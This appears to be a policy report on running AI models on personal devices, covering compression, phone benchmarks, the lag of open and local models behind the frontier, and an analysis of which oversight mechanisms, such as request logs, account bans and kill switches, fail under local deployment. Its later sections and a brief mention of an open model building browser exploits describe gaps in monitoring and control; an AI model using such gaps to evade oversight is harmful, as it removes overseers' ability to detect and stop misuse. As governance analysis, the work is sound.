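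A less compressed "4-bit" version of the same model, which actually averages 5.2 bits per weight, keeps 99.9% of the original score but takes up 17.6 gigabytes. An ordinary "2-bit" version, which averages 2.8 bits, takes up 9.4 gigabytes but keeps only 85.5% of the score. It still scores 89 on a broad knowledge test but falls to 57.5 on a hard maths competition where the original scores 93. PrismML's 1-bit version scores higher overall than the 2-bit version at less than half the size, which is a real achievement if others can reproduce it.

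PrismML ran these tests on H100s in a data centre. Compression has the same effect on accuracy wherever the model runs, but a phone user has to wait for the reasoning. Generating ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 15 minutes on the iPhone and use 15% of the battery.

In September PrismML released a second generation, which it describes as nearly lossless in *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*. It compresses the newer Qwen3.8 27B to 5.9 gigabytes and keeps 98.2% of its average score, losing about 2 points on tool use and 3 on images. PrismML changed some of the benchmarks between the two releases, so the improvement from 94.6% is only approximate. The announcement covers only a ternary version, which at 5.9 gigabytes leaves an iPhone app no working memory, so the gain so far is for laptops and desktops.

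### What phone-sized models can do

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) is a broader and more independent comparison. It scored 41 models, all compressed to 4 bits or fewer, and 33 of them ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Liquid AI, which makes some of the models, measured the speeds, and Artificial Analysis checked its method. The main score is the average of five tests covering tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and competition maths. Artificial Analysis left out long agent tasks because small models rarely finish any of them.

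| Model | Score with up to 16,000 tokens | Score with one minute per answer | Seconds for a standard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 14 | More than 25 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 | 5.7 |

The standard question is the same size as the one in the laptop example, which took about twelve seconds. The first column of scores assumes the user will wait a long time. Nanbeige writes 14 tokens a second, so in one minute it produces about 850 tokens, and most of its reasoning is cut off before it reaches an answer. The 16,000-token allowance is also generous, since real phone apps often allow fewer than 4,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*.

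Much of the recent progress in small models comes from making them reason for longer, which suits a data centre much better than a phone. Even without long reasoning, better models can be slower. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of Alibaba's half-billion-weight Qwen model on a Pixel 8 Pro. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 17% to 42%, while speed fell by 24%.

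Bonsai would be slower than any of the phone models that Artificial Analysis timed at launch. Based on PrismML's figures, an iPhone running it would need about 9 seconds to read the standard question and 23 to write the answer. It isn't clear that Bonsai is worth the wait. On a test of following precise instructions, its 1-bit version scores 52%, while LFM2.5-2.6B, which has a tenth as many weights, scores 59%. On a maths test that both companies use, Bonsai scores 98% and Nanbeige 96%. The two companies ran the tests differently, so small gaps mean little, but a model with ten times as many weights should have a larger advantage than this. Artificial Analysis plans a fair comparison, which would give a heavily compressed large model and a lightly compressed small one the same amount of memory.

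#### Mixture-of-experts models

The winner under the one-minute limit, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, is a *mixture of experts*. Such a model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and a small part of the network chooses which groups to use for each token. This one has about 8 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion for each token. In the bandwidth formula, only the weights it uses count as bytes read, so it can write several times faster than an ordinary model of the same size.

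A mixture of experts saves no memory, because the next token may need a different expert. At 4 bits each, all 8 billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes. The design therefore suits a desktop or laptop with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth better than a phone, where memory runs out first. A phone can keep some experts in flash storage and load them as needed, but flash is many times slower than memory.

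### How far compression can go

Kumar and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Precision*, from 2024, gives the clearest account of when rounding the weights does damage. They trained more than 465 language models and fitted a formula for the error that rounding adds:

added error = *C* × (*D*ᵃ / *N*ᵇ) × *e*^(−*P*/*c*)

Here *D* is the amount of training data, *N* the number of weights and *P* the number of bits left per weight. The other letters are constants determined by experiment. The last factor means that each bit removed does more harm than the one before. The middle factor means that rounding does more harm to a model with few weights that was trained on a lot of data. This describes phone models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to make up for their small size. Kumar and colleagues found that, past a certain point, extra training data makes the rounded model worse. Their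 largest models had only 1.7 billion weights, so applying the formula to one with 27 billion is an extrapolation.

The formula describes rounding after training. Developers can avoid part of the damage by continuing to train the model with its coarse weights, so that it learns to work with them. *ParetoQ*, a 2025 paper from Meta, compared different precisions under this kind of training. Down to 3 bits, the retrained models stayed close to the originals. At 2 bits or fewer, their internal workings changed drastically. For a given file size, ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models generally did better than 4-bit or 1-bit ones. That fits the results for Bonsai, whose ternary version loses only half as much as the 1-bit one. PrismML uses 1 bit on the phone because of the memory limit.

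The main alternative to shrinking a model is distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". The student may learn from the teacher's answers and also from the probability the teacher gives each possible next token, which carries more information than the answer alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its large reasoning model R1, to train much smaller models. A student with 7 billion weights solved 55.5% of the problems in a maths competition, against 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight model to reason by trial and error, without a teacher. It solved 47% of the same problems, compared with 72.6% for a student of the same size.

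These results come from maths, where a good method matters more than a large store of facts, so they may overstate how well distillation works in other subjects. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, also from 2025, Apple researchers found that a student beats an ordinarily trained model of the same size only up to a certain amount of training. A stronger teacher doesn't always help, because a small student may be unable to imitate it.

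#### How many facts fit into a gigabyte

Small models are much worse at factual recall than at solving problems. In Artificial Analysis' phone tests, the best model answered only 15% of the factual questions correctly, while several scored above 90% in maths. The questions are deliberately obscure, but a given number of weights can also store only a limited amount of information.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, from 2024. They generated biographies of fictional people with random birthdays, employers, universities and other details, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the text contained. Then they trained models of different sizes on it and calculated how much each had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures. Rounding the weights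 to 8 bits lost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per weight.

By these figures, 4 gigabytes of memory could hold 4 billion weights at 8 bits each, and those weights could store up to 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte, of facts. The same memory could hold 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, but they would store only about 5.6 billion bits. So rounding a larger model's weights to fit it on a phone doesn't let the phone store more facts, even if the larger model is more skilled. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a mixture-of-experts model used under a tenth of its weights for each token and still stored almost as much as an ordinary model with the same total number of weights.

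Training with coarse weights might store facts more efficiently than rounding does, but no file can hold more information than its own size. At 2 bits of facts per weight, the original Qwen model could store up to 6.8 gigabytes of facts. The 1-bit version is 3.9 gigabytes, so if the original were full, compression would have to destroy many of those facts. The original probably isn't full, since most facts on the internet appear far fewer than 1,000 times. Compression clearly lowered the score on a broad knowledge test, but only from 93% to 83%.

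In a 2025 follow-up, *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and got a higher number, about 3.6 bits memorised per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 bits to 32 hardly increased it. Random strings have to be learned exactly, while a model has to recognise a fact in many wordings, so 2 bits may still be the better estimate for useful knowledge. By either estimate, a broadly knowledgeable model would be too large for a phone. At 2 bits per weight, even Byrnes's low guess of 10 gigabytes for a brain's knowledge would take 40 billion weights, which need 40 gigabytes at 8 bits each.

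### Looking things up

A model doesn't need to store facts in its weights if it can look them up. Small models are already fairly good at using tools, and the best one in Artificial Analysis' tests scored 77% on the tool-use part of the benchmark. In 2022, DeepMind's RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the weights, by finding relevant passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens. That much text would take up several terabytes, more than any phone can store, but English Wikipedia compresses to about 25 gigabytes and fits easily.

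For each question, Geyko and colleagues looked up the four most relevant items from a user's past activity and gave them to their 3-billion-weight model along with the question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 54% at sorting news articles the way that user would, and from 14% to 28% at tagging films.

Geyko and colleagues also used the phone to train a small set of additional weights, called an *adapter*, on one person's history. The main model stays unchanged, so the training fits into 6 gigabytes. For film tagging, the adapter raised accuracy from 37% to 49%, about as much as the same training did on a server. Most of that gain went to a few people with long histories, and in server tests of six other tasks, personal adapters changed little. Training on the median history took three minutes. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took an hour and three-quarters and nearly half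 the battery, with the app open and the screen on throughout. A phone can therefore adapt a model to its owner without sending anything to a company, but the model must first be trained on each task with many people's data, which the researchers did on a server.

Looking things up also takes time and memory, because the phone has to process whatever it finds. Bonsai reads 111 tokens a second on an iPhone, so three web pages of 2,000 tokens each would take almost a minute before the model could start its answer. Even with earlier results saved, the median request from GitHub's coding agent would take Bonsai more than a minute, and an agent may make hundreds of requests in one job. The median request's 68,000 tokens of context would also bring the phone to about its memory limit.

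The model must also detect gaps in its knowledge. When LFM2.5-2.6B failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 21% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer. The figure was 67% for Nanbeige and 99% for one version of Qwen3.5 9B. A model that so often answers wrongly instead of declining may not search when it should. The skill to judge whether a source is reliable or to combine ten documents into an argument also has to come from the model's weights, because a search engine can't supply it.

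Where a local model looks up information affects the user's privacy. Searching the user's own files, or an encyclopedia stored on the phone, reveals nothing to anyone, though the encyclopedia will gradually go out of date. But if someone describes a medical problem and the model searches the web for a rare disease, the search company sees the name of the disease and probably the user's internet address. It doesn't see the rest of the conversation, which a cloud AI provider would, but a series of searches can still reveal a lot.

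PrismML recommends having a local model handle private and routine work and a frontier model in the cloud take the hardest steps. This does not settle which model should handle a hard question about a private matter. The arrangement would also let the cloud provider see the hardest steps, where a frontier model helps most. But the user decides whether to allow that, and anyone who wants to hide their activity can disconnect the device and make do with the small local model.

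## Trend data: how far personal devices trail the best models

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, measured how long the abilities of the best models take to reach a home computer. It used a PC with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500. The best open-weight models that fit on the card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

### How Epoch measured the consumer lag

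Epoch first worked out which models would fit in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. The key-value cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes and other software takes about 2, which leaves room for roughly 40 billion weights at a little over 4 bits each. The limit was 28 billion on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, so some of the progress Epoch measured came from switching to a card with more memory.

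For each of four tests, Epoch then plotted scores against release dates and drew two trend lines, one through the best models that fit on a graphics card and one through the frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the science test GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024.

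| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter lags are partly the same measurement. On LM Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the lag is much longer.

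Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B may be an example in Epoch's data. It scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude scored 77%. Tuning would explain the difference, but so might the model's size, because a 4-billion-weight model has less room for the facts that a broad exam tests.

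On LM Arena, the small models were also improving faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models. At those rates the lag would shrink by almost seven months every year, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, contained no newer measurement for consumer hardware in late November 2026, so it doesn't show whether the lag did shrink.

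### Phones and laptops

An RTX 5090 isn't portable, so Epoch's result is about private AI at home and not about phones. But Epoch AI also collected scores for a few models that would fit on a phone at 4 bits per weight. Comparing each score with the first frontier model in the data that did at least as well gives a rough lag for phones in 2025:

| Phone-sized model | Test | Score | First frontier model to match it | Lag |
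|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled to 8 billion weights, May 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 8–9 months |
| Same model | Intelligence Index | 42 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 8–9 months |
| Same model | MMLU-Pro | 74% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 12–13 months |
| Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 11 months |
| Same model | MMLU-Pro | 52% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 17 months |

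That suggests a lag of roughly 9 to 17 months, surprisingly close to the desktop figure. This probably understates the lag for phones, because such tests don't limit how long models can reason. In Artificial Analysis' phone tests, a one-minute limit on answers sharply cut some models' scores.

The 2026 scores are too patchy for a similar estimate, but they show how far small models trail on harder work. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, which relies more on long tasks in coding, science and office work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Artificial Analysis gives 11 points to MiniCPM5, a 15-billion-weight model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, and says no smaller model it has tested scores as high. Even at 4 bits each, MiniCPM5's weights take up 7.5 gigabytes, more than an iPhone app can use. Phone-sized models therefore score below 11, unless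 an extremely compressed one such as Bonsai 27B does better.

Laptop-sized models do better, and the best of them scores 20. Converting these points into a lag in months would require scores for older frontier models on the same version of the index. Scores from earlier versions can't be used because the tests have changed. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, but scores 20 on version 5.

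Three models score 20 on the Intelligence Index, and each generates many tokens per task. Qwen3.8 27B averages about 110,000 output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 158,000 for Nanbeige4.3-33B. On a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory, with model weights stored at 4 bits, Qwen would take about four hours to generate the tokens for one task and Nanbeige more than seven.

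The third, Inkling 2 Mini, would need a little over an hour. It is a mixture of experts that sends each token through some of its layers three times, which adds computation but no extra weights to store. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that a task takes nine minutes on the developer's servers. GPT-6 Luna, a cloud model from OpenAI, scores 28 at a quarter of the cost.

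### Open-weight models of any size

News reports often give a much shorter lag, about three months. That figure is for the best open-weight models, most of which no personal device can run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

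The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Raschka's figures for release days show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. He adds that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

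The lag also depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A few months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, reported a similar lag for a newer open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

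| Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | 3 months | Raschka |

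Open models tend to trail closed ones by more on tests that their developers can't practise on. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, where 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. But version 5 also dropped some tests and made others harder, so keeping questions or answers private may explain only part of the change.

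A model that trails by six months can still do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

#### What the leading open models run on

Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model at the top of Raschka's list, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, as much memory as 44 RTX 5090s combined. An iPhone app can use less than 1/200 of that amount.

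Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is smaller, with 744 billion weights, which take up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits. It is a mixture of experts and uses 40 billion of its weights for each token. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) mentions two machines that can run it, Nvidia's DGX Station, which is a workstation that stands under a desk, and a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Both are a very different class of hardware from a single gaming card. Ahmad Osman is enthusiastic about such machines, and he runs a company that helps people set up local AI.

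A company, a university or a rich hobbyist can therefore run a model about as good as the best models from three to six months ago without an AI provider monitoring its use. For most people, private AI means running a model on a gaming graphics card, a laptop or a phone, and the models that fit on those devices are much further behind.

### How fast models shrink

Models on personal devices will stay a short time behind the best models only if developers keep fitting the same abilities into fewer weights. Two studies have used different methods to measure how fast this happens.

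For *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at RAND, downloaded the results of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on the website Hugging Face. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, maths, science and instruction following, then picked a target, such as an average of 35%. For each date, he took all the models that had beaten the target by then and found the size that a quarter of them were at or below. That size fell about tenfold in a year.

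The past year Puri refers to probably ended around February 2025, when, according to Epoch, the leaderboard closed. His 35% target was modest, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Because he used the smallest quarter of models rather than the single smallest, the result depends partly on what people chose to upload. Hundreds of variations on one good small model would lower it. Puri warns that developers may have fitted their models to the tests, and that a high score doesn't make a model useful.

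The other measurement is the *densing law* of Xiao and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They began with a family of reference models of different sizes and worked out how scores rise with size in that family. For any other model, they could then calculate how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. Dividing this by the model's real size gives its *capability density*:

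density = size of the equally good reference model ÷ actual size

A model with 4 billion weights that scores as well as an 8-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 51 open models from their scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, so the number of weights needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 11 in a year (2^(12/3.5)).

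The two results agree well but aren't fully independent, because both rely on the same kind of exam and some of the same tests. Xiao and colleagues also studied only base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions or work as agents.

Smaller successors don't always keep all of a larger model's abilities. Osman says that Qwen3.6 27B beat Qwen3.5 397B, a model with nearly fifteen times as many weights, within two or three months. But according to the write-up of his talk, the smaller model wins on some coding tests, while the larger one still wins several comparisons in knowledge and reasoning. That fits the limit Allen-Zhu and Li found on how many facts a model's weights can store.

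### What long reasoning costs a device

Until about 2024, most progress at the frontier came from larger training runs. A training run produces a file of weights that anyone with a copy can use. Since then, more of the progress has come from computation done when the model is used. The model may reason at length before it answers, try a problem several times, or split a job among several agents. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if good answers need a lot of computation each time, having the weights is worth less, because the owner still has to pay for that computation.

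Longer reasoning outputs slow a personal device and use more of its memory. Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year, and that some already averaged 20,000 tokens. At that length, the key-value cache on a gaming card grows from about 7 gigabytes to about 16. An RTX 5090 would then have room for roughly 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion, so its owner would have to choose between a larger model and longer reasoning.

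Teams of agents multiply the computing needed. If a data centre runs a hundred agents for an hour, a machine that can run only one at a time would need about four days to do the same job. Osman says he could run about 15 agents at once, each using a 27-billion-weight model, on a home server with eight RTX 3090 gaming cards. He doesn't say how fast they worked, and most people own far fewer than eight cards.

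Ord also points out that developers can spend the extra computation during training instead. They let a model reason at great length, keep the best results and train it to reach them more directly. The gains end up in the weights, so the user needs little extra computation to benefit from them. DeepSeek did something like this when it trained small models on R1's worked solutions. Long reasoning therefore gives data centres an advantage when it first appears, and small models can later gain part of the benefit. But they can't gain all of it if a task requires many steps, such as searching through a large program or running experiments.

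### Cheaper access and better performance

Small devices may not catch up with the best models, even if every improvement in efficiency makes models cheaper to run. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). An improvement has an *access effect*, meaning that more people can afford a given level of ability, and a *performance effect*, meaning that people who could already afford that level can now get something better for the same money. They wrote about the cost of training, but the argument also applies to running models.

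If developers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the weights, a model that needed 400 billion weights will need only 40 billion and fit on a gaming card. The company that ran the original in its data centre can apply the same methods to another 400-billion-weight model, which should be about as good as a 4-trillion-weight model would have been before. The card's owner gets last year's best model, but the company's best model improves by about as much.

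In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes the same pattern in the market. A task becomes very cheap once an open model can do it, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. This leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

The gap can still stop mattering for a particular task once a personal device does it well enough. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, the writer Saagar Pateder concludes that most everyday uses will reach a point where a smarter model adds little. Pateder asks Claude about cooking, fitness and cars, and has noticed no great improvement with the newest model. *Intelligence per Watt* reports high success rates for local models on chat questions, which is consistent with this conclusion.

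The same is true of harmful purposes, so the access effect is the important one for oversight. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a set of slides for the World Bank, MIT economist Neil Thompson describes two possibilities. If only large models have advanced abilities, he argues, a few companies or countries will dominate, and protecting their models' weights from theft becomes crucial. If small models have them too, both developing countries and cybercriminals get better tools. By Pilz, Heim and Brown's reasoning, both can be true of the same ability at different times, because it appears first in the largest systems and reaches everyone else later.

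### Forecasts for personal hardware

Several people have predicted which AI models will run on home devices, and by when. The forecasts here were all made in 2026, by people ranging from social media users to a founder with something to sell.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Osman | Mid-2026 | A model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027 |
| Yuchen Jin | August 2026 | A gaming PC will run a model as good as Claude Fable 5 "at decent speed" by the end of 2027 |
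| Pateder | June 2026 | Models of the class of Anthropic's Mythos will spread throughout the world by 2029 |

Osman calls his forecast conservative, and it fits the densing law. He is predicting a new model with GLM-5.2's abilities, since GLM-5.2 itself will never fit on the card. Going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights to the 40 billion that fit takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months at one every 3.5 months. He allowed 17 or 18 months.

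In a post that ℏεsam (2026) shared on X, Jin bases his forecast on speed. In 2024, a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 ran a 70-billion-weight Llama at about 2 tokens a second. In 2026, one with an RTX 5090 runs the 284-billion-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24 tokens a second. Most of the weights of a model that size have to be stored in the computer's ordinary memory, which Epoch's method doesn't allow.

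This greatly affects when the forecast could come true. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and by Raschka's count Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, matched it in December. If the densing law holds from there, a 284-billion-weight model could match them by mid-2027, well before Jin's date. A model that fits entirely on the card would take until spring 2028. ℏεsam's own prediction, which may have been a joke, was that a Raspberry Pi would run open models at the level of Mythos by 2027. By this reckoning that is much too early, because a Raspberry Pi is a tiny, cheap computer with at most half the card's memory.

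Pateder's forecast is for ordinary laptops. He assumes that open models trail the frontier by about four months and that laptops don't improve, which he considers conservative. His dates are for equal benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months. That extra time is as long as the entire lag Epoch finds for consumer hardware, but it seems reasonable given how much worse open models do on private tests.

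Earlier forecasts are harder to find, and even harder to score. Osman says he predicted in December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and that this had happened by March. He names no benchmark, so only his own judgement supports the claim that the forecast came true. He also says, again without naming a test, that an iPhone can now match GPT-4o. Epoch's data partly support the iPhone claim, since the 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model of May 2025 equalled GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and beat it on GPQA-Diamond.

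Such forecasts can also be tested by applying the densing law to an old model. Epoch lists the GPT-4 of June 2023 with 1.8 trillion weights, an estimate that OpenAI has never confirmed. Under the law, the number of weights needed to match it should have fallen to 27 billion after about six halvings, or 21 months. Google's Gemma 2 27B overtook it on LM Arena after twelve months, with 1,286 points to 1,275. The best model on Epoch's list by then was GPT-4o, with 1,343. With that lead, people would have preferred GPT-4o's answer to Gemma's about 58% of the time.

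## Legal and technical analysis: which forms of oversight depend on a provider

Governments and companies oversee AI models in at least nine ways. Most depend on a company controlling the computer that runs the model, so they fail when the model runs on the user's own computer.

| Form of oversight | Who acts | What they must see or control | On a private device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of requests | The company hosting the model | Questions and answers | Fails |
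| Identity checks | The host | Who holds each account | Fails |
| Account bans | The host | Access to the servers | Fails |
| Updates and withdrawal | The developer | Every running copy | Works only if the owner cooperates |
| Incident reporting | The developer | Evidence of harm | The duty remains, but the developer learns much less |
| Staged release | The developer | Who can get the model | Ends when the developer publishes the weights |
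| Cloud-provider checks | Companies that rent out computers | The customer and the size of the job | Fails, except for work done on rented machines |
| Compute thresholds | Regulators and developers | The amount of training computation | Works before release, but many small models fall below the threshold |
| Chip export controls | Governments and chip sellers | Where chips go | Does nothing about devices people already own |

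### While the model runs

A company that hosts a model can keep a record of requests as well as check them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90, although some customers get permission to keep their content out of OpenAI's logs. Records matter because a single request rarely shows what someone is planning. A question about a chemical may be homework, but a provider with logs can see whether the same account has asked twenty related questions. If the model runs on a private device, requests are logged only if the owner chooses to log them.

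Hosts also have some information about their customers. Anthropic, for example, asks for identity documents in some circumstances. The operator of a website that offers weights for download could ask for names too, but can't tell who runs the copies that downloaders pass on to others.

A host that finds misuse of its cloud service can slow, suspend or close the account. Local models weaken even this power, because a banned customer can switch to one. By Epoch's 2025 figures, a customer with a top gaming card would then be using a model 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The shorter this lag, the less capability a banned customer loses.

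A host can fix a fault for all its users at once, or retire a model. The developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope people install it. Most honest users probably will, so updates still prevent accidents, but anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. Withdrawal is even less effective. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a model trained on a notoriously hateful section of the website 4chan. Hugging Face quickly took it down, but people could still download it elsewhere.

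California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required a "kill switch" to fully shut down models that exceeded certain levels of risk, including copies and modified versions. A developer could have complied only for copies on machines it controlled. The governor vetoed the bill, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI rules through June 2026, finds no such provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

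Incident-reporting duties still apply after a developer publishes a model's weights, but they are less effective. Without logs, the developer has to hear about harm from victims, police or the press. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while in California and the EU the deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

### Before anyone runs the model

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few trusted users first and lets in more people as it learns how they use it. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. An order like this can work only if people reach the model through a company,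 because a government can't recall weights once they are published.

The developer of an open model can also begin with trusted testers, but it can't return to that stage after publication.

Cloud-provider checks would work more like the checks banks make on their customers. Ansari discusses Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify who is using it to develop advanced AI. Such checks could catch someone who rents a cluster to train a dangerous model. A cloud company might also notice a customer running thousands of copies of an open model, even without reading what the copies write, but it can't see what people run on their computers at home.

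Chip export controls apply at the earliest stage. By restricting sales of powerful chips to certain countries or buyers, a government can make it harder for them to train large models or serve millions of people. One person running one model needs very little hardware by comparison, and the gaming cards people already own would still work if all sales stopped.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has made a much more detailed list of the ways to oversee a model in use. It has twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is accurate, and seven for enforcement. Ansari studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and gave each mechanism one of four ratings:

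| Rating | Meaning | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of further work | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | The idea exists, but nobody has put it into production | 1 |

The fifteen mechanisms include usage records, output filters, rate limits and account suspension. A mechanism can get the top rating, "deployable", even if nobody has shown that it would satisfy a regulator. Reports on a model's test results get this rating, for instance, although readers have to trust the company that wrote them. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two.

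Ansari then rates the twenty mechanisms against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate.

Ansari rates the other three as partial protection against such a state. One runs the model in a sealed part of the processor that can prove what it ran, and another cryptographically signs the model's calls to other software. The third is rate limiting, which Ansari includes because even a state would need a commercial platform to operate on a large scale. That rating seems too high, since a state with its own data centres might not need one.

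A state can escape most of these mechanisms by running the model on its own machines, outside any commercial platform. A laptop owner can do the same without a state's resources. Ansari treats local deployment as a gap in coverage and doesn't rate it separately, so the good ratings against weak opponents apply only to people who use a commercial service. For example, Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with few resources, meaning someone who runs a model for themselves or others. But nobody could impose any of them on a deployer who downloaded an open model and ran it at home.

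### When nobody can see the deployment

Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in a review of research on what he calls "local AI". He argues that AI policy tacitly assumes that regulators can identify an organisation that runs the model. Authorities can't enforce a rule about how people use a model if they don't know that anyone is running it. To find out, they would have to monitor personal computers, which he considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

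He gives the example of China, whose "Great Firewall" can block foreign AI services, but a model that has been downloaded or carried in on a disk can run without the internet. China and the EU also require labels on AI-generated content, but someone with a local model can leave them out or strip them from other people's images. A developer's licence can forbid certain uses of its model, but the developer usually enforces the ban by cutting off access to its own servers, which doesn't stop someone running a local copy.

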